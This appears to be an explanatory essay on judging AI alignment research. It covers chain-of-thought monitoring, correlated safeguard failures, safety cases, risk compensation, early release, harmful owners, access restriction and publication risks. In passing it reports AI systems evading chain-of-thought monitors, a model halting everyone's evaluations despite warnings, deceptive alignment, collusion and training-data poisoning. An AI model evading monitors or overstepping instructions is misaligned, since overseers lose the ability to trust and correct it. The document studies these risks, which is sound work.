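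This evidence may not last. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model's chain of thought was less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

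OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. If the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought, some of that difference could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. But poorer detection is unlikely to explain all of it, because OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries.

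OpenAI's overview mostly reports improvements, but it includes the unfavourable finding, which counts against dismissing the document as safety-washing. OpenAI also concluded that developers need ways to check alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Outside experts were more worried about the precedent. According to Fortune (2026), several feared that other companies would adopt and extend Astra's design until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

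### Why a second safeguard may add little

A developer that can't fully trust any one safeguard will usually add others. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same circumstances:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

Suppose each of two safeguards fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the second fails in half the cases where the first does, both fail 5% of the time. If they always fail together, both fail 10% of the time, and the second safeguard adds no protection. Dung and Mai extend the calculation to ten safeguards. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they always fail together.

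They compared seven alignment techniques to see which case is more realistic. Two of these, RLHF and debate, were mentioned earlier. In AI feedback, a model rates answers using written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed design that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and the developer trains a stronger system on the combined result.

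Dung and Mai then considered which of seven conditions could make each technique fail.

| Condition | Techniques that it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Deceptive alignment appears early in development | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
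| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes wider misbehaviour | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

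RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already build models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A company that uses all three may have much less protection than it appears to. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last condition in the table would clearly make both fail. However, Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses debate.

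The comparison rests on argument rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. The table omits three combinations that they consider unclear. In their summary, they say iterated amplification is not prone to deceptive alignment or collusion, but elsewhere they say it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a weakness may not always fail together, and nobody has measured how often they would.

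The arithmetic still matters when choosing what to fund. Suppose a developer already has a safeguard that fails 10% of the time. One research team offers a second safeguard that fails 5% of the time, but always when the existing one also fails. Another team offers one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the existing one. Both layers would fail together 5% of the time with the first team's safeguard and 2% of the time with the second team's, so the less reliable safeguard is the better addition.

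Some of the most independent protections may be entirely separate from the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions controls on the materials someone would need for a biological attack. If a chatbot's safeguards fail, a supplier can still prevent the attack by refusing to sell those materials.

### What to check before relying on a result

The developer or researcher should first name the exact hazard, as in a grant proposal, so that nobody assumes the tests covered more than they did. Li and colleagues recommend that the safety score be reported with a measure of how easily models can recognise the benchmark as a test. That would help readers decide how much to discount a good result.

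Researchers should also say whether they expect the result to hold for stronger systems. Guest and colleagues want them to do this whenever they publicise a method. The most useful statement would name the assumption the method depends on, such as that people can judge the answers or that the chain of thought stays informative, so that everyone knows what would make the result out of date. After OpenAI's findings on Astra, for example, a developer should recheck any safety claim that relies on reading a similar model's reasoning.

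Outsiders should then assess the evidence. They have less incentive than the developer to conclude that a system is ready for release, though many auditors depend on AI companies for access or income. Guest and colleagues also suggest that government agencies commission experts to assess claims about alignment research and publish their verdicts. To give companies a reason to do good work, these experts should be willing to praise it, even when it comes from a company they distrust.

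Bengio and colleagues warn that outside testers' failure to find risks doesn't show that the risks are low. The result can depend on who the testers are, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. An audit that lists these conditions is much easier to interpret than one that reports only that the model passed.

Finally, the developer should keep the power to withdraw the system, because all the earlier checks can fail. Guest and colleagues recommend offering a model through an online service that the developer controls. The developer can then restrict the model or switch it off if new evidence shows that it is more dangerous than expected. A developer can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of users.

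A reversible release only helps if somebody is looking for problems and has the authority to act on them. Withdrawing a popular model will cost its developer money and annoy customers, so it is better to decide in advance what evidence would justify it. Withdrawal also can't undo harm that has already happened. Guest and colleagues point out that a system could cause a catastrophe before release, so a developer may need some of these checks when deciding whether to start or continue training.

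### Safety cases and their limits

A developer can combine its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents this as one way for developers of the most advanced systems to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. The idea comes from older industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

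In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch a safety case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the system sabotages the work, for instance by producing false results. Their argument is that the system has learned to debate well, that good debating requires it to be mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest in use, and that its remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. To support the last claim, they imagine running the system in an offline data centre that its operators regularly reset.

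Setting out the argument like this shows where it is weak. Debate training might fail to reveal dishonesty if the model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a robust way to rule this out, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong alignment argument based on their sketch.

Großmann doubts that any finite set of tests could settle the matter. He cites mathematical results showing that, for a sufficiently general system, no amount of observation can certify good behaviour across an unlimited range of situations. These are worst-case results, and he accepts that narrow, well-specified goals can be achieved under restricted conditions. These results therefore weaken the claim that a general-purpose chatbot is aligned everywhere more than they weaken a safety case for one system in one closed setting.

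Feakins and colleagues object, more practically, that AI researchers have mostly treated the safety case as a justification for release, written once the system exists. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case written at the end can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues also discuss a critic, Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make developers reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence, from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

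Defenders can also say that imperfect evidence is better than none. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several flawed arguments could together make a decent safety case if they are independent. Tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings might be independent of each other, but two behavioural tests would not be if the model can recognise both as tests.

But imperfect evidence only helps if the people relying on it know how imperfect it is. In the earlier example, a pass lowered the chance of misalignment from 20% to 12%, even though a misaligned model could recognise the test half the time. Suppose the developer will release a model only if that chance is below 5%. If the developer doesn't know that a misaligned model can recognise the test, it will calculate 2.4% and release the model, whereas without the test it would have waited.

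## Working out whether a safer system will be released too early or serve a harmful owner

A developer that knows exactly how risky its system is may still release it too early, because it bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Alignment research can therefore lead into the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe, where a system is safe enough for its developer to release but still too dangerous for society. Society is worse off there than with a very unsafe system, which stays in the laboratory, or a very safe one, which does little damage.

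### How a safer system can leave society worse off

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a system. In this invented case, release would earn the company 10 units and benefit society as a whole by 30. A catastrophe would cost the company 50 and society 1,000. Society's figures include the company's. If *p* is the chance that release leads to a catastrophe, the expected results of release are:

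company: 10 − 50*p*

society: 30 − 1,000*p*

The company gains from release if the risk is below 10 ÷ 50 = 20%. Society gains only if the risk is below 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%. The valley is the range between 3% and 20%.

| Risk of catastrophe | Company's expected result if it releases | Does it release? | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −10 | No | 0 |
| 15% | 2.5 | Yes | −120 |
| 10% | 5 | Yes | −70 |
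| 2% | 9 | Yes | 10 |

At a 40% risk, the company keeps the system in the laboratory, and society neither gains nor loses. Alignment work that cuts the risk to 10% makes release profitable, so the company releases the system and society's expected result falls from 0 to −70. If the work had cut the risk to 2%, the expected result would have risen to 10.

A funder therefore needs to know what the company would do without the research. If it would release the system with a 15% risk anyway, cutting the risk to 10% improves society's result by 50. The research does harm only when it leads a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

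The two thresholds differ because the company receives a third of the benefit but bears only a twentieth of the loss. A third is 6.7 times a twentieth, so the 20% threshold is 6.7 times the 3% threshold. If the company's shares of the benefit and the loss were equal, the thresholds would be equal and there would be no valley.

Researchers may keep working after the release and eventually bring the risk down to 2%. Whether that makes up for the early release depends on how long they take. If the figures describe one year of use, each year at 10% brings an expected loss of 70, which would take seven years at 2% to recover.

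### What makes the valley wider or narrower

The example assumes the company knows the risk. A company that believed the risk was half its true level would release the system at any true risk up to 40%, so it could enter the valley without realising. The false confidence described earlier makes this more likely.

It also assumes that the company cares only about itself. If it gave other people's gains and losses a tenth of the weight of its own, its threshold would fall from 20% to 12 ÷ 145, or about 8%. Competition can raise the threshold. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead.

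Society may also lose more by waiting than the example suggests. If the system would speed up the search for new medicines, its benefit to society might be 150 units instead of 30, and society would gain from release at any risk below 15%. Holding one system back also prevents less harm if a competitor is about to release something equally dangerous.

Guest and colleagues point out that regulators, other researchers and the public can make this mistake as well as the company. They all influence whether a system comes out, and better safety results may lead any of them to drop their objections too soon. A developer can also make the same mistake before release, when deciding whether to train a system or let its own staff use it.

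Companies don't always release a system as soon as they could profit from it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, yet in April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to certain customers. But Anthropic's staff were already using the model widely for research, model training and security.

Before paying for safety work on a particular system, a funder can ask the developer what level of risk it would accept for release and what level it expects to remain after the work. If the developer won't name an acceptable level, the funder has a reason for caution. The funder could also make the grant conditional on the developer not releasing the system until it passes an agreed test.

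### When people take more risks with safer systems

The dangerous valley is an example of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk. Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss. The company in the example has both motives, because alignment work makes a catastrophe less likely and other people would suffer most of the harm.

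In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled risk compensation in a race between two states for a dangerous technology. At each step, a state can wait and learn more, or build one of two versions now. The capable version gives it a better chance of winning than the cautious one, but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. Making the capable version safer reduces the damage it would do, but may also lead a state to choose it over the cautious one, so total risk can rise at first. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements only reduce the risk.

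In the model, safety research was more likely to help when the two states were bitter enemies, even though hostility itself either raised the risk of disaster or left it unchanged. Bitter enemies need less encouragement to deploy the dangerous version, so safety research is less likely to change their choice and more likely to reduce the harm from a choice they would have made anyway. The same was true of the company that would have released its system at 15%.

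Evidence from road safety and sport suggests that risk compensation occurs but may be only partial. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) summarises a 1975 finding by Sam Peltzman that compulsory seat belts were associated with more aggressive driving, which offset part of their protection. A later study found more aggressive play in youth ice hockey where helmets were compulsory. Some theorists argue that people keep to a target level of risk and so eventually cancel out any safety improvement. A partial offset doesn't support that claim, and Fukui doesn't report how large either effect was.

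Total risk is the risk of each use multiplied by the amount of use, so it matters how much use increases. If alignment work halves the chance that an AI agent does serious damage on a task, and people respond by giving it 50% more tasks, total risk falls by a quarter instead of a half. Total risk rises only if they give it more than twice as many tasks, or much more dangerous ones.

There are two reasons to expect a larger offset with AI than with seat belts. A developer bears only part of the harm from its system, whereas a driver who takes a corner too fast may be the one who gets hurt. Use of AI can also grow far more than a person's driving time, because a company that comes to trust an agent can run thousands of copies.

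Early evidence on how people use AI agents is consistent with risk compensation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users gave it more autonomy. The experienced users may have come to trust it more, or they may have been setting harder tasks or using a better version. The study doesn't show that they took more risk overall.

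Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows that a better-aligned model can be more dangerous. Anthropic rated the overall risk of the model acting harmfully on its own as "very low, but higher than for previous models", because the model was more capable and people used it more autonomously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's comparison with a seasoned mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice. Greater capability may account for much of the increase, so the case doesn't show how much less careful people became because the model was better aligned.

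The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a small failure that shows the risk of giving a model more freedom. When a researcher asked an earlier version of the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful.

Fukui also compares risk compensation with his own experiments, in which groups of AI agents talked to each other. When he instructed more of the agents to behave well, a measure of harmful group behaviour fell in English but rose in Japanese, though the rise appeared in only some of the models he tested. This is a reason to test safeguards in more than one language, but it isn't evidence about risk compensation, since nobody in the experiment chose to take more risk in response to a safer system.

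### The climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, make a more pessimistic argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. The three philosophers think that safety measures may do the same for AI. Their argument has four premises:

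1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to turn out.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

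It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is implausible. They ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general, since some, such as sterilising a scalpel, don't lead to greater danger later.

Some possible critics, whom Cappelen and colleagues call optimists, reject the first premise because they think safeguards can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and that reliability becomes harder to improve as it approaches perfection, whereas causing damage takes no precision. AI could help design the safeguards, but then safety and danger would both fluctuate, and a single bad period could be enough for a disaster.

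Others would concentrate on limiting the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues answer that repairing harm is usually harder than preventing it, and that measures to limit damage may also delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. But they accept that a safeguard might do more good than harm if it can also stop a failure that has already begun. Handles fixed to a rock would let a climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell. For AI, the equivalent might be a reliable way to shut a system down. Training that only makes a system fail less often is more like chalk, which helps the climber get higher but can't stop her fall.

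A third group says the argument focuses too much on the first failure. Society might learn from a serious failure, the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm, or the final catastrophe might happen whatever we do, in which case we may as well prevent the smaller failures before it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each later failure, that the benefits are speculative, and that AI that seems safe could attract more investment and bring the catastrophe forward. They admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks only a serious failure would make people stop.

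This third reply seems the strongest. An early accident leaves the world better off only if it changes what happens later. Suppose that, without a certain safeguard, an AI accident kills 20,000 people, and a stronger system later threatens to kill a million. The safeguard would prevent the early accident. If that accident would have had a 30% chance of prompting reforms that prevent the later disaster, expected deaths without the safeguard are

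20,000 + 0.7 × 1,000,000 = 720,000

If the safeguard has a 40% chance of preventing the later disaster, expected deaths with it are 600,000, so it is worth having. If its chance is 20%, expected deaths are 800,000 and Cappelen and colleagues are right. So the choice depends on whether the safeguard or the early accident is more likely to prevent the large disaster. Cappelen and colleagues assume that failure is certain, which gives the safeguard almost no chance of doing so. The chance assigned to the early accident is also hard to defend. The misbehaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for instance, drew a lot of attention but did not clearly change what companies did.

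Readers raised other objections to the paper in *AI safety a climb to Armageddon*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One commenter accepted that his own proposed alignment methods were open to the criticism, but noted that companies seemed to be rushing ahead even without promising methods. Another complained that the paper overlooked pausing or halting AI development, the main measure some safety advocates want. In the paper's climbing analogy, a pause keeps the climber where she is, so the argument gives no reason to oppose it. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their view.

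*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) instead compares safety knowledge to a mountaineer's adjustment to altitude. It builds up with time on the mountain and protects her at every greater height, and a safety rule forbids her to go higher than her body is ready for. If this is the better comparison, safety work done now makes later systems less dangerous. However, a climber can't know before the trip how quickly she will adjust, and some safety knowledge, such as how to train on human feedback, may not carry over to stronger systems.

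Two of the philosophers, Cappelen and Hawthorne, have since worked with Simon Goldstein on whether AI will destroy humanity. They examine an argument whose premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. One critic replied that people could survive by aligning such systems with human values. In response, the three restated several doubts about this, including the concern that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. The exchange bears on the climbing argument, whose first premise is much weaker if alignment has a good chance of working.

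The dangerous valley is easier to escape than the climb. The valley exists because the developer's interests differ from society's, and enough further alignment work will get a system across it. The climb could trap even a developer that cared about everyone equally, and each improvement that failed to prevent the disaster would make the disaster worse. A funder worried about the valley should pay for more alignment work or press for controls on release, while one worried about the climb should prefer slower development and measures that limit the damage.

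### When the owner is the danger

The bad principal problem arises when the person or organisation that an AI system obeys wants to use it to do harm. For example, a totalitarian government could use well-aligned systems to watch its whole population and entrench its power. Alignment would make these systems more useful to the government and remove its fear that they might cause an accident or turn against it.

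*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues the goals of its operator, meaning whoever creates and controls it. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applications and leaves out race to avoid bias. The program learns to use names and addresses instead, and makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted didn't want that result. In another example, Mark builds a system that keeps people on his social network for as long as possible. When he finds that it increases political polarisation, he does nothing. His system has direct alignment but not social alignment.

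Better engineering would help Ted, who wants the right thing, but not the people harmed by Mark's system, which already does what Mark wants. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment usually needs outside intervention, through laws, social norms, markets or the design of the technology. They also accept that ideal social alignment is unattainable in practice, so society can only ever give AI systems a more limited set of instructions.

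A harmful owner could be much smaller than a government. People trying to seize power have usually needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them may refuse, leak the plan or desert. If obedient AI systems could do their work, a much smaller group might succeed. Today's systems can't replace an army or a civil service, but each task they take over removes some people who could have refused.

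The group might even be a few employees acting without their company's knowledge. Anthropic says it can't definitively rule out someone deliberately corrupting a model's training data, although it takes measures to limit the risk. An insider who did this might be able to make the system secretly serve them. The company's "very low" risk rating leaves out intentional misuse, so it doesn't cover the risk from an owner who wants to do harm.

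A developer could train its systems to refuse certain orders from anyone, including its own executives. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude and, in its risk assessment, classes actions contrary to that constitution as a form of misalignment. Publishing such a document lets outsiders compare the company's conduct with its promises. But whoever controls the training can change the rules, so these rules protect the public only if someone outside the company can check how it trained the model.

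Guest and colleagues note that the bad principal problem could also include principals who try to act ethically and legally but are mistaken about how. Screening out obvious criminals won't catch them. Not all misuse is a bad principal problem, because when a customer has bad intentions, better alignment with the developer reduces the danger.

### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies work better against early release and others against a harmful owner. In the table below, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

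| Remedy | Effect on early release | Effect on a harmful owner |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A regulator can block a system that is too risky for society | It can refuse a malicious company, but doesn't restrain a malicious government |
| Liability | A catastrophe costs the developer more | Weak against anyone who controls the courts or doesn't expect to face them |
| Security for model weights | Thieves can't release a stolen system | Outsiders can't take the system over, but its owner still can misuse it |
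| Limits on computing power | Fewer developers can build the riskiest systems | Malicious groups can't build their own, but permitted developers gain power |

In the worked example, a licensing body could set the limit at society's 3% and block the release at 10%. It would have to estimate the risk accurately. If it believed the risk was half its true level, it would approve systems with a true risk of up to 6%. Guest and colleagues think a government's incentives may be closer to society's than a company's are, partly because a government gains less from any one release. But governments have interests of their own, and industry can influence regulators. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that national-security reasoning has been used to justify faster adoption of AI at lower safety thresholds, which could leave a country's infrastructure open to attack.

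A licence also needs to cover the right companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular field, such as hospital care. In the model, weak safety rules that apply only to the specialist can make the product less safe. Adequate standards for both companies made it safer and better than no regulation or rules for only one.

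Liability can lower the risk of catastrophe that a developer will accept. In the example, the company's threshold falls to society's 3% if it loses about 333 units in a catastrophe, which means paying about 283 in compensation on top of the 50 it already loses. Making it pay for the whole loss would make it too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only a third of the benefit. It would release a system only if the risk were below 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%, so it would hold back some systems that were good for society.

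The main weakness of liability is that companies can go bankrupt. If this company's total assets were worth 100 units, it couldn't lose more than that, so no court award could lower its threshold below 10%. The alignment work that cut the risk from 40% to 10% would bring the risk right to that threshold. Compulsory insurance might help, if insurers could price a risk with no track record.

Guest and colleagues also mention a windfall clause, under which developers share any profits above a very high level. This reduces what the company gains from release. To lower its threshold to 3%, the company would have to give up 8.5 of its 10 units, and the clause would have no effect if profits never reached the agreed level.

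Security for model weights matters because safeguards are easy to remove from a copy. Guest and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which researchers removed most of a language model's safety training with ordinary computers and only hundreds of dollars. Good security protects the public from thieves without restricting what the developer chooses to share. It is the easiest of these remedies to defend, but it leaves the owner in full control of the model.

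Governments could also limit access to large computer clusters through licences or export controls, but it is difficult to choose who may use them. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which cheaper computing can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. Subsidising a developer that is much more careful about safety than its competitors often helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can do harm. A government that wants to favour one company would therefore need good evidence that it is much more careful than the others.

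### Restricting access without concentrating power

Mythos Preview illustrates the case for restriction. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports Anthropic's claim that the model found thousands of serious security flaws in popular operating systems, web browsers and other software. When the model was announced, 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and Anthropic hadn't said how many it had confirmed. The company gave selected partners access first so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before criminals got a similar tool. Releasing the model to everyone at once would have given attackers the same information as these partners.

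However, restricting access also gives power to the company that controls it. The company chooses whose software gets protection first, and it holds a list of flaws that an attacker would pay for. It may also have commercial reasons to limit access. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic tried to stop rivals from using its later Fable model for advanced machine-learning work that might help them train leading models. This might slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's position, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason mattered.

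Governments can use the same control. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's page, reports that access to both models was suspended on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive, and that Anthropic was working to restore it. Customers who depend on one company's service can lose it through a decision they had no part in.

Open release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, avoids this dependence. Researchers can study the model without its developer's permission, which would make safety audits more independent. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to an outside company, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt it. No company or government can switch off every copy. If the greatest danger is that a small group will control the only powerful systems, open release is itself a safeguard.

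How well open release works as a safeguard depends on the threat. If one party uses AI to spread propaganda or dominate a market, others can use their own copies to respond. But if someone uses AI to make a pathogen, other people's copies may not help in time. Open release also can't be undone.

Limiting a dangerous system to fewer developers makes misuse less likely but can make it more harmful. Suppose ten developers can build the system and each has an independent 5% chance of misusing it. The chance that at least one misuses it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only two can build it, the chance falls to about 10%, but each developer would have fewer rivals able to resist it. The limit increases expected harm if misuse by one of the two would do more than about four times as much harm as misuse by one of the ten.

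Guest and colleagues point out that there are many options between these extremes. Besides offering the model through an online service, a developer could give independent researchers deeper access, or publish the weights later, once defenders have had time to prepare and stronger models have made the old one less of a threat.

Restricting access to a model is easier to justify when the restriction addresses a specific danger and has an end date. The developer of a model that finds security flaws, for example, could explain how it chose its partners, let other organisations apply, and set a date for reviewing the restriction. Someone independent should also be able to see how the developer and its government use the model, since the restriction increases their power. If the review date passes and the developer keeps the restriction without naming a remaining danger, it may be protecting its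 own position.

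## Deciding whether to publish a finding or act alone

Researchers can't take back a finding once they have published it, and publication can do harm in three ways. A method for making AI safer may also help someone build a more capable system. Warnings about powerful AI may persuade people to build it before a rival does. Because developers train models on text from the internet, descriptions of misaligned AI may influence how later models behave. Withholding a finding can also do harm, and it achieves little if another researcher publishes the same thing.

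### Findings that help both safety and capabilities

Suppose a team learns to use a model's internal signals to detect when the model is losing track of a long task. A safety engineer could use this to stop an AI agent before it does damage, and a capabilities engineer could use it to build agents that work for longer without help. Publishing the finding could therefore worsen the relative progress problem, even if the team only meant to improve safety.

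Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider sharing such "dual-use" findings only with people working on safeguards for powerful systems. They say the British institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have expressed some intention to help with this. But they think restricted sharing will often be inappropriate, because it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes a finding harder to check and build on.

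Restricted sharing may also fail to keep a finding from the companies best able to turn it into a more capable product. Many of the people who build safeguards for the most powerful systems work for the companies that train those systems, so a list of trusted recipients could include them while excluding university researchers. Before agreeing to restricted sharing, a funder should ask who would be on the list and whether they could keep the finding from colleagues who work on capabilities.

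### Did warnings about AI create the companies that build it?

Arguments that AI could be very dangerous usually involve a claim that it could be very powerful, which may attract people as well as alarm them. Guest and colleagues point out that concern about large-scale risks helped motivate the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to varying degrees.

OpenAI is the best-documented case, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made many of its founders' emails public. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be better if Google did not develop it first (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). That November, according to emails published by OpenAI, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever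 and Greg Brockman, wrote in 2017 that the company's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship".

These fears were partly about a rival, DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In a 2016 email quoted by Tom's Hardware, Musk said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Money mattered too. In their 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had let the prospect of financial returns within two or three years drive their decisions.

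At the trial in 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI would not exist if Google's co-founder Larry Page had not called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer argued in reply that Musk was at least as interested in profit as the people he was suing. The judge was sceptical too, noting that Musk had started his own AI company despite the risks he described. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that she later dismissed his claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. But she had told the lawyers that AI's dangers were not on trial, so the verdict is weak evidence about anyone's motives. The emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit.

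TIME reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, talked to job applicants about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky had earlier inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an investor. Yudkowsky is now known for arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, but he started out wanting to speed up its arrival, so his enthusiasm may have inspired people more than his warnings did. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Windows Central relays an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that each company was started because its founders didn't trust the previous one.

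The usual counterargument is that others would have built the same systems. Musk testified that Google already had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). If so, powerful AI was coming with or without OpenAI, and a competitor whose founders worried about safety may have been better than one whose founders didn't.

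This is a good reply to the claim that warnings caused powerful AI to exist, but not to the claim that they made it arrive sooner. A second well-funded laboratory gives the first a reason to hurry, as Google did after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The founders also used the same argument as a reason to start. Everyone who starts a laboratory because they think somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and that they would be more careful, adds a competitor.

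A warning today probably has much less effect. Companies and governments have heard for years that AI could be extremely powerful, and Guest and colleagues already thought in 2023 that one more warning might make little difference. They are more worried about discussions of military uses, because people tend to think of national security as a contest that one side must lose. A researcher briefing defence officials could instead stress how unreliable AI systems can be in combat, which is true and gives officials a reason for caution.

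### Does writing about misaligned AI make it more likely?

A chatbot's training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in many documents. Some of these documents are about AI systems that deceive their makers or refuse to be switched off. If the developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it might behave like the AI systems those documents describe.

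Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a fairly small model (6.9 billion parameters), each on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers replaced about 9% of the data to remove most discussion of AI, along with text about villainous machines such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles and research papers, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents described AI systems choosing a harmful action in one version's data and a good action in the other's.

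To measure misalignment, the researchers used 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from blog posts, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in the questions from blog posts and podcasts. They didn't cover those in the textbook questions, which the researchers used to test whether the effect carried over to other situations. The last column below shows results after all four versions had gone through the same further training as chatbots, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

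| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, textbook situations | Situations covered, after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned examples had a large benefit that lasted through the later training, though they lowered scores on tests of general ability by a few points. The misaligned examples did much less harm. They raised the rate of misaligned behaviour by six percentage points in the situations they covered and not at all in the textbook ones. After chatbot training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

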